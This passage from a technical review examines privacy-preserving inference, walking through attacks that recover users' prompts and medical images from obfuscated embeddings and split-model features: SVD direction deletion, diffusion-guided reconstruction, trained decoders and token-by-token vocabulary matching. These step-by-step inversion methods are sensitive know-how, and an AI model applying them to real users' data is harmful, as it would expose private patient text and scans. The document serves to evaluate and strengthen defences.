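The first term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the model gives "benign" 0.9 and "malignant" 0.1 on the plain input. The divergence is about 0.04 if the protected input gives 0.8 and 0.2, and about 0.37 if it gives 0.5 and 0.5. The second term penalises a $z$ that points too nearly along the same line as $h$. The third penalises the encryptor if two different keys give outputs less than $m$ apart for the same $h$. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ rise gradually at the start of training and drop whenever the first term grows too large. The encryptor also rescales $z$ to the original length of $h$.

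Cao and colleagues trained on 65,000 examples and tested four open-weight models on ten benchmarks. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of tokens whose correct row was among the ten nearest in the embedding table.

| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, protected | Perplexity, plain | Perplexity, protected | Found by lookup |
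|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | 74.8% | 6.73 | 6.94 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.7% | 70.8% | 7.59 | 7.69 | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 59.7% | 58.8% | 9.63 | 12.58 | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.3% | 48.0% | 8.63 | 11.27 | 6.6% |

Accuracy changed more on individual benchmarks than these averages show. The smallest model's average rose under protection only because its accuracy on film-review sentiment jumped from 58.0% to 73.3%. Its accuracy fell on six of the other nine benchmarks. A 15-point rise on one task means the transform changed many of the model's answers, even if the changes were for the better.

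The privacy figures for the larger models are close to perfect, but they cover only the lookup attack. A stronger attack, which tests candidate tokens in the model itself, recovered up to 18% of tokens, even with common words such as "the" and "is" excluded.

The most informative result is an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. Cao and colleagues attacked three versions of the encryptor on Qwen3-32B. The figures are the attacker's success rates.

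| Version | Attacker lacks the encryptor's weights | Attacker has the weights but not the right key | Attacker has the weights and the right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 0.01% | 100% | (no key to have) |
| Key, trained without the third loss term | 0.00% | 100% | 100% |
| Key, trained with the third loss term | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

Without a key, an attacker who has the encryptor recovers everything. Adding a key as an extra input helps only if training forces the encryptor to use it, because otherwise the network learns to ignore it. In the full version, an attacker needs the right key to recover anything, and with it recovers everything. All the protection against someone who has the encryptor therefore comes from keeping the key secret, and none comes from the vectors being nearly perpendicular to the originals.

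Ciphers also depend on a secret key, but the failure of a wrong-key attack is much weaker evidence of security than the decades cryptographers have spent trying to break common ciphers without the key. Cao and colleagues assume an operator with unlimited computing power, who could in principle try keys until the traffic decoded into readable text. A more practical attacker could run the encryptor under thousands of its own keys and look for features that all the shifts share. If they shared enough, it could remove the shifts without knowing the key. None of the earlier systems that Roopa and Roopa survey, including OSNIP, came with a test of this kind.

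### The transform for Qwen3.8-27B

Roopa and Roopa, who work at a company called Spinal, built a similar transform without a key and then ran such a test on it. The user's side computes

$$Z = E + a\Delta + \xi \odot \sigma$$

where each row of $E$ is the plain vector of one token, $\Delta$ holds the learned shifts, and $a$ is a strength setting between 0 and 1. The last term is random noise $\xi$, scaled by learned amounts $\sigma$. The noise was on during training and off in all the results that follow.

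A network with 55.6 million parameters computes the shifts in three steps:

1. It compresses each token's vector from 5,120 numbers to 1,024 and adds a code for the token's position in the prompt.
2. Three transformer layers mix information across the prompt, so the word "mass" gets a different shift in a radiology report than in a physics text.
3. A matrix with 1,024 rows expands the result back to 5,120 numbers, which are the token's shift.

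The third step makes every shift a weighted sum of the same 1,024 rows, so all the shifts lie in a subspace of at most 1,024 of the 5,120 dimensions. The shifts leave $E$ unchanged in the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 4,096, and the attack exploits this.

The training loss combines the KL divergence, a penalty on the cosine between the plain and protected vectors, a penalty for changing a vector's length, and a very small reward for larger noise. Before training, the matrix in the third step is all zeros, so the transform sends $E$ unchanged and the KL divergence is exactly zero. The cosine penalty, which Roopa and Roopa call the hiding term, pushes the protected vectors away from the plain ones. They trained the transform on 800 instruction prompts of at most 96 tokens, using one graphics processor.

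The 1,490 questions on which accuracy fell from 82.3% to 80.7% came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. By the measure Cao and colleagues use, this transform keeps 98.1% of the model's original performance, close to the 98.5% they report for one of their models. OSNIP may therefore change a similar number of individual answers, which its published averages wouldn't show. The transform made 68 of the model's originally correct answers wrong, or 5.5% of them (95% confidence interval 4.5% to 6.7%). The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats questions from the same subject as independent.

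On the same questions, the hiding rate averaged over prompts was 30.1%, counting only content tokens (everything except formatting markers). Pooling the tokens from all the prompts gives 24.9%, because long prompts have lower hiding rates and contribute more tokens. The rate was 41.5% for prompts of up to 96 tokens and 13.0% for prompts of 385 or more, which would include a detailed consultation note. This may be because the transform was trained only on short prompts, though Roopa and Roopa didn't test that.

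The hiding term had a weight of 0.3 in the main run. Raising it to 0.5, 0.7 or 1.0 increased the hiding rate to between 35% and 40% but roughly doubled the number of broken answers, to between 134 and 156. Adding 2,000 training examples improved both measures slightly in two runs, whereas adding 6,000 increased the number of broken answers to 102 and 72.

These results are hard to reconcile with OSNIP's, since the two transforms have nearly the same objective and Cao and colleagues report almost complete hiding with almost no loss in performance. They trained on far more varied data, and their cosine penalty stops applying once the cosine is small enough, which may explain some of the gap. Nobody has yet run both transforms on the same model and questions.

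### What the hiding rate measures

For example, the lookup fails for a vocabulary of three tokens with the embeddings A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 4) when the transform adds 5 along the third axis.

| Protected vector | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Lookup returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A becomes (1, 0, 5) | 5.0 | 5.2 | 1.4 | C |
| B becomes (0, 1, 5) | 5.2 | 5.0 | 1.4 | C |
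| C becomes (0, 0, 9) | 9.1 | 9.1 | 5.0 | C |

The lookup reads everything as C. Two of the three tokens decode wrongly, so the hiding rate is 67%.

The size of the shift alone doesn't decide this. If the strength is 0.4, the shift is 2 and A becomes (1, 0, 2). The vector has moved by twice its own length, yet it is 2.0 from A and 2.2 from C, so the lookup still gets it right. In general, a shift of length $s$ in direction $u$ makes the lookup prefer row $e_j$ to the true row $e_i$ only when

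$$2s\, u \cdot (e_j - e_i) > \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert^2$$

For A and C this means $8s > 17$, or a shift longer than 2.125. The shift must move the vector far enough towards some other row. If $u$ is at right angles to the line between the two rows, no shift is long enough. According to *Privacy from Symmetry*, the token vectors of large models are nearly at right angles to one another, which makes the lookup very reliable on unprotected vectors and means that only a substantial change can defeat it.

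The condition explains what Roopa and Roopa saw when they turned down the strength of their transform. At half strength, the hiding rate was zero because no vector was closer to another token's row than to its own, but 33 answers had broken. At a strength of 0.8, the hiding rate was 1.1%, with 48 answers broken. Even a small shift affects the model's output, but the lookup still recovers the right token until the vector is closer to another row. They found no intermediate setting that hid a useful share of the tokens with only a small loss of accuracy.

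### Removing the shift

In the three-token example, the shift affects only the third coordinate. An adversary who knows this can delete that coordinate from the protected vector. Protected A becomes (1, 0, 0) and protected B becomes (0, 1, 0), which match rows A and B exactly. Protected C becomes (0, 0, 0), which is closer to A and B than to C, so the adversary should delete the third coordinate from the table as well. Row C then also becomes (0, 0, 0), an exact match. The adversary loses only the information the original vectors held in the third coordinate. For example, it couldn't tell C from a fourth token at (0, 0, 2).

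Deletion works even when the adversary doesn't know the size of the shift. The transform for Qwen3.8-27B might add 5 to A in one sentence and 7 in another, so subtracting a fixed amount would fail, but deleting the axis removes both shifts.

The adversary has to find the right directions first, and for this Roopa and Roopa let it run a copy of the transform on inputs of its own. The attack goes as follows:

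1. Choose some prompts and run them through the transform. The adversary knows $E$ for its own prompts and sees $Z$, so it can compute the shift of every token as $Z - E = \Delta$.
2. Stack the shifts as the rows of a matrix and apply a singular value decomposition, or SVD. This standard calculation returns a list of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the shifts' combined squared length each one accounts for. Given the shifts (0, 0, 5) and (0, 0, 7), the first direction is (0, 0, 1) and accounts for everything.
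3. Keep the first 64 directions as the columns of a matrix $V$. For each vector $z$ that a user sends, compute $z' = z - VV^\top z$, which deletes the part of $z$ that lies along those directions.
4. Look up the row of the embedding table nearest to $z'$.

The adversary doesn't have to train anything. Finding 64 directions takes at least 64 shifts, and each content token in a chosen prompt supplies one, so a few paragraphs of text might be enough.

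Roopa and Roopa used this attack to recover all 2,794 content tokens of the 96 short prompts, which the transform hadn't seen in training. The hiding rate on those prompts was 59.7%.

The architecture allows the shifts to occupy up to 1,024 dimensions, but deleting 64 was enough. The trained shifts must be concentrated in a few directions, and what remained after the deletion was too small to move any vector past the boundary with another token. The deletion removes only 1.25% of the 5,120 dimensions in each token's vector, so the attack can use the ordinary embedding table without the extra deletion that token C needed in the small example.

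So a low hiding rate shows that the text is exposed, since anyone can run the lookup, but a high rate shows little. OSNIP's ablation gives an even starker example. For the version without a key, the simple attack had a success rate of 0.01%, but an attacker who had the encryptor recovered everything.

In all 42 pairings, the directions found with one trained copy of the transform also worked against inputs protected by another. Roopa and Roopa conclude that the directions come from the architecture and the training recipe, not from a particular training run.

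Separate copies of the transform may learn similar directions partly because they all train against the same frozen weights, and training rewards shifts that barely affect Qwen3.8-27B. If so, someone who holds the model can find the directions by training their own transform, without any help from the clinic. The training that Roopa and Roopa describe needs only 800 prompts and one processor. However, the copies whose training they describe in detail either started from the same random seed or continued from the same parent, so they might resemble one another more than independently trained copies would. An independent team could settle this with little compute by training copies from different random weights.

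### How far the result reaches

Roopa and Roopa tried only one kind of attack, deleting directions, but it succeeded completely against this transform. A repaired version that withstood it might still be broken by another kind, such as a network trained to invert the transform, which they did not try.

The results also cover only the transform with its noise turned off. The noise term in the formula acts on all 5,120 dimensions separately, so an adversary couldn't remove it by deleting the 64 directions. Turning the noise on might have changed little, though, because the reward for larger noise was so weak in training that it had almost no effect. The results don't cover designs that get their protection mainly from noise.

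The largest gap concerns an adversary who only watches traffic. This adversary can't choose inputs, so it doesn't know $E$ and can't compute the shifts directly. Roopa and Roopa expect it to succeed anyway, by using the tokens that still decode correctly as matched pairs. On the MMLU questions, these were about three quarters of the content tokens. The adversary would have to filter out the rest, perhaps by keeping only the stretches that read as sensible text. In an earlier pilot on a 7-billion-parameter model, their one attack of this kind had to guess $E$ and recovered nothing.

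Published passive attacks don't fill the gap. *A Novel Semantic Manifold Alignment Attack against Embedding-to-Embedding Obfuscation in Privacy-Preserving LLMs* describes one that needs neither the model's weights nor matched pairs. It treats each distinct protected vector as a word in an unknown language and infers its meaning from the vectors that tend to appear near it. It recovers text well when a token always has the same protected vector, which can happen if the user of a keyed transform never changes the key. The transform for Qwen3.8-27B gives the same token a different vector in each context, and the paper says the attack may not work well on such mappings. In practice, an operator has little reason to remain passive, since it can try to train its own copy of the transform.

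Roopa and Roopa work for the company that built the transform, and they haven't published the trained weights, the code or the records behind their figures, so outsiders can't check the accuracy results or the count of 2,794 recovered tokens. They also set pass and fail conditions in advance for the accuracy tests but not for the attack, which they describe as exploratory. But a company has no obvious motive to exaggerate the failure of its own design, and the main evidence for the attack doesn't depend on the unpublished files. Anyone can see from the formula that the shifts leave at least 4,096 dimensions of $E$ untouched, whatever values training gives the weights.

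The formula also suggests two repairs. A designer could widen the 1,024-number bottleneck until the shifts spread across all 5,120 dimensions, so that deleting them would delete the text too. That would stop this attack, but the transform would still have no secret, and an adversary with a copy could train a decoder on as many matched pairs as they liked. The designer could instead add a key, as in OSNIP, but would then have to keep it secret and show that the shifts under different keys have no small set of directions in common. Roopa and Roopa tested neither repair and don't know whether the model would stay as accurate with either.

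## Reconstructing images from obfuscated features

An adversary who holds the model can look up a token in a table but not a chest scan, because a scan can be almost any arrangement of pixel values. The adversary instead has to construct an image that fits the protected input.

The usual setting is split inference with an image classifier, where the clinic's device obfuscates the features before sending them. The function $E$ covers everything the device does, including the obfuscation, so the protected input for an image $x$ is $z = E(x)$.

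### Searching for the picture or training a decoder

One attack is a search for a picture $u$ whose features match the ones the clinic sent:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_u \lVert E(u) - z \rVert^2 + \lambda R(u)$$

The term $R(u)$ measures how unlike a real picture $u$ is, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so smooth pictures score low. The search works like this:

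1. Start with any picture, such as random noise.
2. Run it through $E$ and compute the quantity in the formula.
3. Work out how a small change in each pixel would affect that quantity, and adjust every pixel slightly to lower it.
4. Repeat, often thousands of times.

The adversary needs the weights of $E$ for step 3, but it doesn't need any other pictures.

The smoothness term matters because many pictures can have the same features. Suppose a picture has two pixels with whole-number brightness from 0 to 10, and $E$ outputs only their sum. If $z = 10$, then (0, 10), (3, 7) and (5, 5) all match exactly. Total variation is 10 for the first, 4 for the second and 0 for the third, so the search returns (5, 5). That is usually a sensible guess, but it is wrong if the two pixels straddle the edge of a tumour. Reconstructions from this version of the attack therefore tend to be blurred.

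The other attack trains a decoder, a network $G$ that turns features back into pictures. The adversary collects pictures like the ones it expects, such as public chest scans, runs each through $E$, and trains $G$ on the resulting pairs to minimise

$$\sum_u \lVert G(E(u)) - u \rVert^2$$

It then feeds the clinic's $z$ to $G$ and gets a picture in one step. The attack requires running $E$ but not seeing inside it, so any chosen-input adversary with suitable pictures can carry it out.

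A model holder can often do both. Lei, Chen and Chen (2025) point out in *DRAG* that many systems now use a public image encoder with unchanged weights, so the operator already has $E$. If the clinic's device runs a specially trained $E$ instead, under Kerckhoffs's rule we should assume that the adversary has a copy. A passive adversary has a harder job because it has to build a substitute for $E$ from the protected features alone. Much of the research on this case assumes that the adversary took part in training the model.

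### Training against a stand-in attacker

The main defence uses the decoder attack as a training exercise. Li, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *DeepObfuscator*, train four networks together on photographs of faces. The obfuscator runs on the user's phone and a classifier on the server does the intended task, such as detecting a smile. A stand-in reconstructor tries to redraw the face from the features, and a stand-in attribute classifier tries to read off something private, such as gender. Training cycles through four small batches of photographs:

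1. Adjust the obfuscator to make the reconstructor fail while the smile classifier still works.
2. Adjust the obfuscator to make the attribute classifier fail while the smile classifier still works.
3. Adjust both stand-in attackers to succeed against the current obfuscator.
4. Adjust the smile classifier to work with the current obfuscator.

In the step aimed at the reconstructor, the obfuscator minimises

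$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_2 \big[ S(x, \hat{x}) - S(n, \hat{x}) \big]$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the redrawn face, $n$ is a picture of pure noise and $S$ is a similarity score. So it learns to send features from which the reconstructor draws something more like noise than like the user.

Li and colleagues measured privacy in four ways, two of which are standard scores of image similarity. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, converts the average squared difference between corresponding pixels into decibels and is higher for closer matches. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small corresponding patches and runs from −1 to 1. Li and colleagues used MS-SSIM, which repeats the comparison at several sizes. The table shows how well a decoder did on each score against three kinds of protected input.

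| What the decoder worked from | MS-SSIM | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary features | 0.946 | 27.8 dB |
| Photographs with random noise added | 0.726 | 17.0 dB |
| DeepObfuscator's features | 0.318 | 6.3 dB |

Three decoders with other architectures did no better against DeepObfuscator. The accuracy of a newly trained gender classifier fell from 97.4% to 58.9%. Forty people each saw ten reconstructed faces and tried to pick the matching person from four photographs. They were right 28% of the time, against 25% for guessing, a difference small enough to be chance. Smile detection accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

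This is better evidence than most defences have, but the same paper also contains warning signs. When Li and colleagues trained only against reconstruction, the redrawn faces looked anonymous, yet a classifier could still identify the person's gender 93.7% of the time. They also tested the method on photographs of 26 drivers, aiming to keep what each driver was doing recognisable while hiding who was driving. Identification accuracy fell from 99.97% to 30.4%, but random guessing among 26 people would be right only about 4% of the time, so the protected features still revealed a good deal about identity.

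Cloak, introduced in *Not All Features Are Equal* (2020), does not train an attacker. It learns how much random noise each feature can take without affecting the answer, treats the features that can take a lot as unnecessary for the task, and sends the service only the rest. The experiments used classifiers for black hair, eyeglasses, gender and smiles.

Cloak measures privacy by mutual information, the average number of bits that the protected input reveals about the original. Training lowers an upper bound on the bits that reveal irrelevant features and raises a lower bound on the bits that reveal relevant ones. This measure has the advantage of not depending on any particular attack, but it treats all bits alike, and very few are needed to identify someone. Singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is 24,576 bits uncompressed,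 so a transform that let through 1% of that number could still reveal who is in it.

### What a low similarity score can't show

Researchers adopted SSIM for privacy because it seemed to match human judgement. *Privacy Partitioning* (2018) describes it as highly consistent with human perception and uses it, among other measures, as a proxy for privacy. Sepehri, Pad and colleagues (2024) still use it this way in *PriPHiT*, a method for protecting photographs during training. They take a fall in average SSIM from 0.89 to 0.29 as a sign that the reconstruction attack failed.

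As with ROUGE-L on text, a low SSIM or PSNR is weak evidence that an attack failed, because both scores compare pixels in matching positions and don't measure whether the person can be identified. A perfect photographic negative of a patient's face would have a very low PSNR and possibly a negative SSIM, but an adversary who recovered it could easily invert it to get the original image. A mirror image would also score badly.

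PSNR has a further oddity that shows up in DeepObfuscator's results. With pixel values from 0 to 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between pixels. A plain grey rectangle with every pixel at 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so its MSE is at most 0.25 and it gets at least 6.02 dB against any picture at all. Against an ordinary photograph, which has few pixels that are pure black or white, it does a good deal better. DeepObfuscator's 6.32 dB therefore means that the decoder did worse than a blank card would have. Li and colleagues had trained their decoder to raise MS-SSIM, so a bad PSNR isn't surprising, but it can't show that the features were empty.

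*Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) ran four attacks on many image classifiers across five datasets and asked several people whether each reconstructed picture was recognisable. PSNR and SSIM correlated only weakly with the answers and often contradicted each other. In an experiment in *LOKI* (2023), which attacks models that many devices train together, a wrong reconstruction had a higher PSNR (15.49 dB) than the correct one (13.56 dB). The correct one had the higher SSIM, so SSIM isn't useless, and the two scores fail in different cases.

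Designing a defence around a score makes this worse. Li and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, PAN, whose training increases the pixel-by-pixel difference between the redrawn face and the original. This training changed several pixels around the face a great deal, but the person remained easy to identify. Li and colleagues took this as a reason to prefer MS-SSIM, but an obfuscator trained to lower MS-SSIM might also do so without hiding who the person is.

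### Cleaning the features first

The other weakness in these measurements is the attack. Like a hiding rate, a reconstruction score shows only what one decoder managed. Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, built a better one. Their chosen-input adversary can't see the weights but has pictures of the same kind that the model learned from, 81,040 of them in the test on celebrity faces. The attack has three parts:

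1. Train an ordinary copy of the classifier, with no defence, on the adversary's own pictures. This "shadow model" supplies clean features for any picture.
2. Run each of the adversary's pictures through both the protected device and the shadow model. Train a network, the feature distiller, to turn the obfuscated features into the clean ones.
3. Train a decoder to turn the distiller's output into pictures. The two networks train in alternation.

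Yang and colleagues tried the attack on three defences: adversarial training against a stand-in reconstructor, random Laplace noise added to the features, and dropout, which here set a random 90% of the features to zero. The table shows results on the faces with ResNet-50 split after its second block of layers. Lower MSE and higher SSIM mean a better reconstruction.

| Defence | MSE, plain decoder | MSE, with distiller | SSIM, plain decoder | SSIM, with distiller |
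|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | – | 0.785 | – |
| Adversarial training | 0.124 | 0.032 | 0.370 | 0.618 |
| Laplace noise | 0.172 | 0.090 | 0.289 | 0.500 |
| Dropout | 0.088 | 0.052 | 0.416 | 0.591 |

The paper's headline 74.2% improvement is the fall in MSE from 0.124 to 0.032 for adversarial training. The improvement is 47.7% for noise and 40.9% for dropout.

The distiller can't add information about the patient, because it computes its output from the obfuscated features alone. Anything the decoder draws correctly from the cleaned features was already in the obfuscated ones or came from the adversary's general knowledge of faces. So the plain decoder's score of 0.370 reflected its own limits as much as the strength of the defence. A better attack could also beat 0.618.

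The attack doesn't need an accurate shadow model. On CIFAR10, shadow models of three different designs were only 61% to 72% accurate, but each roughly doubled the SSIM of reconstructions at the second split point. Strengthening the defence didn't stop the attack either. At the strongest adversarial setting and the earliest split, the distiller still raised SSIM from 0.309 to 0.490. The classifier's accuracy there was 76.5%, compared with 83.1% at the mildest setting.

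Running more of the model on the device protected the images better. When the split came at ResNet-50's average-pooling layer, close to the end of the network, the distiller's improvement to reconstructions from the adversarially trained model shrank from 74.2% to 1.6%. When the split came one layer later, the distiller made the reconstruction slightly worse. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping at least one fully connected layer, which mixes all the features together, on the device. But the clinic would then be running nearly the whole classifier itself, so it would have little reason to use the server.

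Yang and colleagues didn't attack DeepObfuscator itself. Their version of adversarial training is closer to PAN, which Li and colleagues had already found to leave faces recognisable, so DeepObfuscator might have held up better. In *SIMBA*, Singh, Sharma and colleagues (2024) built a common benchmark to resolve this kind of uncertainty. It puts obfuscation methods, reconstruction attacks and evaluation scores in one framework, includes attackers with different levels of knowledge, and comes with a public dataset of obfuscated features for others to attack. Designers can use it to compare defences on equal terms, but a defence that withstands its attacks may still fail against others, and stronger attacks appeared within a year. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) still describes the measurement of these risks as underdeveloped.

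### Attacks that know what pictures look like

Most of the progress since 2019 has come from replacing the smoothness term $R$ with more detailed assumptions about what images look like. According to *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025), attacks moved from total variation to a neural network that favours natural-looking images. Later attacks used image generators. Lei and colleagues describe GLASS, a 2023 attack that searches only among images the generator StyleGAN2 can produce and that got past several published defences.

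Lei and colleagues use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many text-to-image tools. Such a model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and cleaning it a little at a time. Their attack, DRAG, steers this process:

1. Start with pure noise.
2. Have the diffusion model estimate the clean picture hidden in the current noisy one.
3. Run the estimate through $E$ and measure how far its features are from $z$.
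4. Remove a little noise, choosing the next picture so that this distance shrinks.
5. Repeat until no noise is left, going over each noise level several times.

This is the original search with a different way of keeping the picture realistic. At each step, the diffusion model makes the picture look more like a photograph, while the features guide it towards the photograph the clinic sent.

Earlier work had mostly attacked small classifiers, whereas Lei and colleagues attacked CLIP and DINOv2, two large public vision encoders that developers build into many other systems. They report that DRAG reconstructs pictures from deep layers much better than earlier attacks, including GLASS, and that it still succeeds against DISCO and NoPeek, two defences that had done best in earlier comparisons. GLASS even had an advantage, since it used a generator matched to the type of picture, while DRAG used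 the general-purpose Stable Diffusion 1.5 throughout. The main limitation is that the test was small, with only ten pictures from each of three datasets. It also included no medical images. Stable Diffusion may model chest scans poorly, in which case the adversary would want a diffusion model trained on them.

DRAG needs the weights of $E$ and a long search for each picture. *What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) presents FIA-Flow, an attack that needs neither. FIA-Flow is a decoder trained on 4,096 pairs of pictures and features, less than a third of one percent of the ImageNet photo collection. One network converts the features into the compressed format that Stable Diffusion works in, and a second network, adapted from Stable Diffusion, corrects the result in a single step. Because the second network is adapted from a model already trained to generate pictures, the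 adversary needs few examples of its own.

Ren and colleagues tested it on 1,000 pictures, without any obfuscation of the features. One of their measures was how often ResNet-50 gave the reconstruction the same label as the original picture. For features from an early layer of ResNet-50, the rate was 71.3%. For features from its last block, it was 36.8%. The results for AlexNet, an older classifier, show again how little PSNR reveals:

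| Attack on AlexNet's features | PSNR | Reconstructions with the right label |
|---|---|---|
| AR | 18.65 dB | 4.1% |
| DIP | 15.45 dB | 16.1% |
| FIA-Flow without the correcting network | 20.46 dB | 5.7% |
| FIA-Flow | 20.64 dB | 28.8% |

The correcting network raised PSNR by only 0.18 dB but made five times as many pictures recognisable to the classifier. A defence evaluated by PSNR would have looked about equally good against reconstruction with or without the network.

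A reconstruction with the right label may still show the wrong person, however. A generator with a strong prior can fill gaps with plausible inventions, so even if the features reveal only that the picture showed a spaniel, it could produce a convincing image of a different spaniel. This is more likely with deeper features, which hold less information about the particular picture and more about its class. As with a search on the output scores, the adversary might end up with the right disease but partly invented anatomy. To find out how much is real, a tester would have to check whether the reconstruction matches the patient better than it matches other patients with the same diagnosis, and neither paper's main scores measure this.

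### Splitting the features among servers

All of these attacks need the complete features. In *From Split to Share*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) try to keep any single adversary from getting them. In their system, PrivDFS, the user's device runs one light layer and scrambles the result by blurring, mixing, adding noise and rearranging patches. It then divides the features into shares, three by default, and sends each to a different server. Each server processes its share and returns a partial result, and the device combines these into an answer.

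Unlike most transforms, this hides the diagnosis from the server. The device assembles the final answer, so a server running its part of the model sees only a partial result. Liu and colleagues also report that a device with a very light workload matches the privacy of split inference with many layers on the device, while using up to 100 times less computation and losing no accuracy.

PrivDFS is inspired by secret sharing, a cryptographic method that divides a secret so that anyone with too few shares learns nothing about it. Liu and colleagues say that PrivDFS doesn't offer that guarantee. Each share contains real features, with some deliberate overlap between shares, and how much one reveals depends on the adversary. They consider three levels of adversary, with a limited set of pictures similar to the user's, a limited set of exactly the same kind, or an unlimited supply of the same kind.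 They concede that dividing the features isn't enough against an adversary with a lot of matching data, who could train a decoder for each share.

Liu and colleagues add two defenses. The first returns to adversarial training, with a diffusion model acting as the attacker on each share. This attacker is much stronger than DeepObfuscator's, but the obfuscator still learns to lower SSIM and raise MSE, the same scores that people find unreliable. The second gives users different keys, each of which selects one of $k$ ways of scrambling, so that a decoder trained for one doesn't work on another. But the model has to learn to work with all $k$, and they note that a larger $k$ takes more capacity, so $k$ must be far smaller than the $2^{128}$ possible values of a cryptographic key. An adversary with a copy of the software could perhaps train $k$ decoders, run them all and keep the picture that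 looked like a face.

The system also depends on the servers not cooperating. Liu and colleagues assume that fewer than half are compromised, so at most one of three, and that it acts alone. Three machines in one company's data centre would be a single adversary, so the clinic would need to find separate companies that each agreed to run part of the same model and never to share what they received. The part that combines the results is deliberately small and simple.

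### Does it matter that the transform can't be inverted?

The argument from lost information is that a transform that discards information has no inverse. If this held, all of these attacks would fail. Jeremy Samuelson, an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies, makes the argument at length in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* for a system called VEIL. VEIL's encoder compresses each record to a few numbers, sometimes only two, and he claims that inverting it is "logically impossible".

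The proof uses a theorem from topology called invariance of domain. The theorem implies that a continuous function from a region with $D$ dimensions to a space with $E < D$ dimensions must give some distinct inputs the same output. That is correct, but it also holds for a transform that deletes one pixel from a 784-pixel picture of a digit, which hides very little.

The paper goes on to estimate the chance of guessing the input, for an adversary who has the encoder. If each input number takes 32 bits, it gives the chance as

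$$P \approx \frac{1}{2^{32D}} \approx 0$$

This formula doesn't contain $E$, so it gives the same answer however much the encoder keeps. It treats every possible input as an equally likely candidate, including those that don't match $z$. But real inputs aren't equally likely, which is why the two-pixel search could find a sensible guess. There, 11 pairs of pixels add up to 10, so an adversary who considered them equally likely would be right about 9% of the time. Suppose instead that each extra step of difference between the two pixels makes a pair half as likely. Then (5, 5) has a probability of 60%, and there is a 90% chance that both pixels are within one step of 5. The transform is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes only from the adversary's knowledge of pictures.

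The proof assumes the attacker doesn't have this knowledge. It requires the inputs to vary freely in all $D$ dimensions, and not to lie on a smaller surface that the attacker knows. Chest scans fail that condition, since nearly all arrangements of pixels look like static and scans are a tiny, highly patterned subset. A diffusion model trained on scans approximates that subset. Even a plain decoder can reconstruct images without an inverse. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, with no defence, one reconstructed handwritten digits from just 64 features with an average SSIM of 0.709.

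Against an adversary who doesn't have the encoder, the paper makes a stronger claim, that the uncertainty about the input is infinite. The reasoning is that this adversary doesn't know how many numbers the original record contained and must consider every possibility. An operator hired to classify chest scans knows perfectly well what it is receiving. The arithmetic is also wrong. The paper says that the total uncertainty diverges even if the probability of a record with $d$ numbers falls exponentially as $d$ grows. If that probability is $1/2^d$ and each number adds 32 bits of uncertainty, the total is

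$$32 \sum_{d=1}^{\infty} \frac{d}{2^d} = 64 \text{ bits}$$

VEIL's own experiments are more relevant than the proofs. Samuelson trained decoders on pairs of inputs and protected outputs from eight datasets, and compared them with a baseline that ignored the protected output and always guessed the average record. No decoder did significantly better than the baseline. This is surprising for handwritten digits, because VEIL's two numbers are enough to identify the digit 98.6% of the time. A decoder that drew an average 7 whenever it recognised a 7 should have beaten the baseline, which always drew the average of all ten digits. On clothing pictures and mammograms, the decoders did far worse than the baseline. The decoders probably trained badly, so their failure is poor evidence that the protected outputs contained no information about the inputs.

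The attribute tests did find leaks in the digits and the clothing. A classifier could tell whether a digit was odd or even 35 points more often than the baseline, and whether a garment was for the upper body 40 points more often. Both attributes follow from the label the encoder was trained to preserve. On the other six datasets, including the mammograms and two sets of credit records, the attack found nothing significant. An encoder that reduces a scan to two numbers may well discard most of the patient's anatomy, but that depends on what it was trained to keep, and testing it requires a decoder at least as good as the ones from 2025.

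## Recovering text by testing candidate tokens in the model

An adversary has far fewer possibilities to search when recovering text than when recovering a scan. Each position in the clinic's note holds one token from a fixed list, so someone who holds the model can run every token on the list through it to see which one fits.

This matters most for split inference, because the hidden states that the clinic's device sends already mix in information from earlier tokens, which makes the nearest-neighbour lookup unreliable. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts from such states almost perfectly, using a method they call vocabulary matching. They describe it in detail in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025).

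### One token at a time

In nearly all current language models, each token's state depends on that token and the ones before it, never on later ones. Write $\psi_l$ for the first $l$ layers and $h_i$ for the state that the clinic sends for position $i$. Then $h_1$ depends only on the first token, $h_2$ on the first two, and so on. The adversary exploits this as follows:

1. Run every token in the vocabulary through the first $l$ layers as a one-token prompt. Keep the token whose state is closest to $h_1$.
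2. Put that token first and run every possible two-token prompt. Keep the second token whose state is closest to $h_2$.
3. Continue in the same way to the end of the prompt.

At position $i$, the adversary computes

$$\hat{x}_i = \arg\min_v \lVert \psi_l(\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_{i-1}, v)_i - h_i \rVert_1$$

where $v$ ranges over the vocabulary and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors' numbers.

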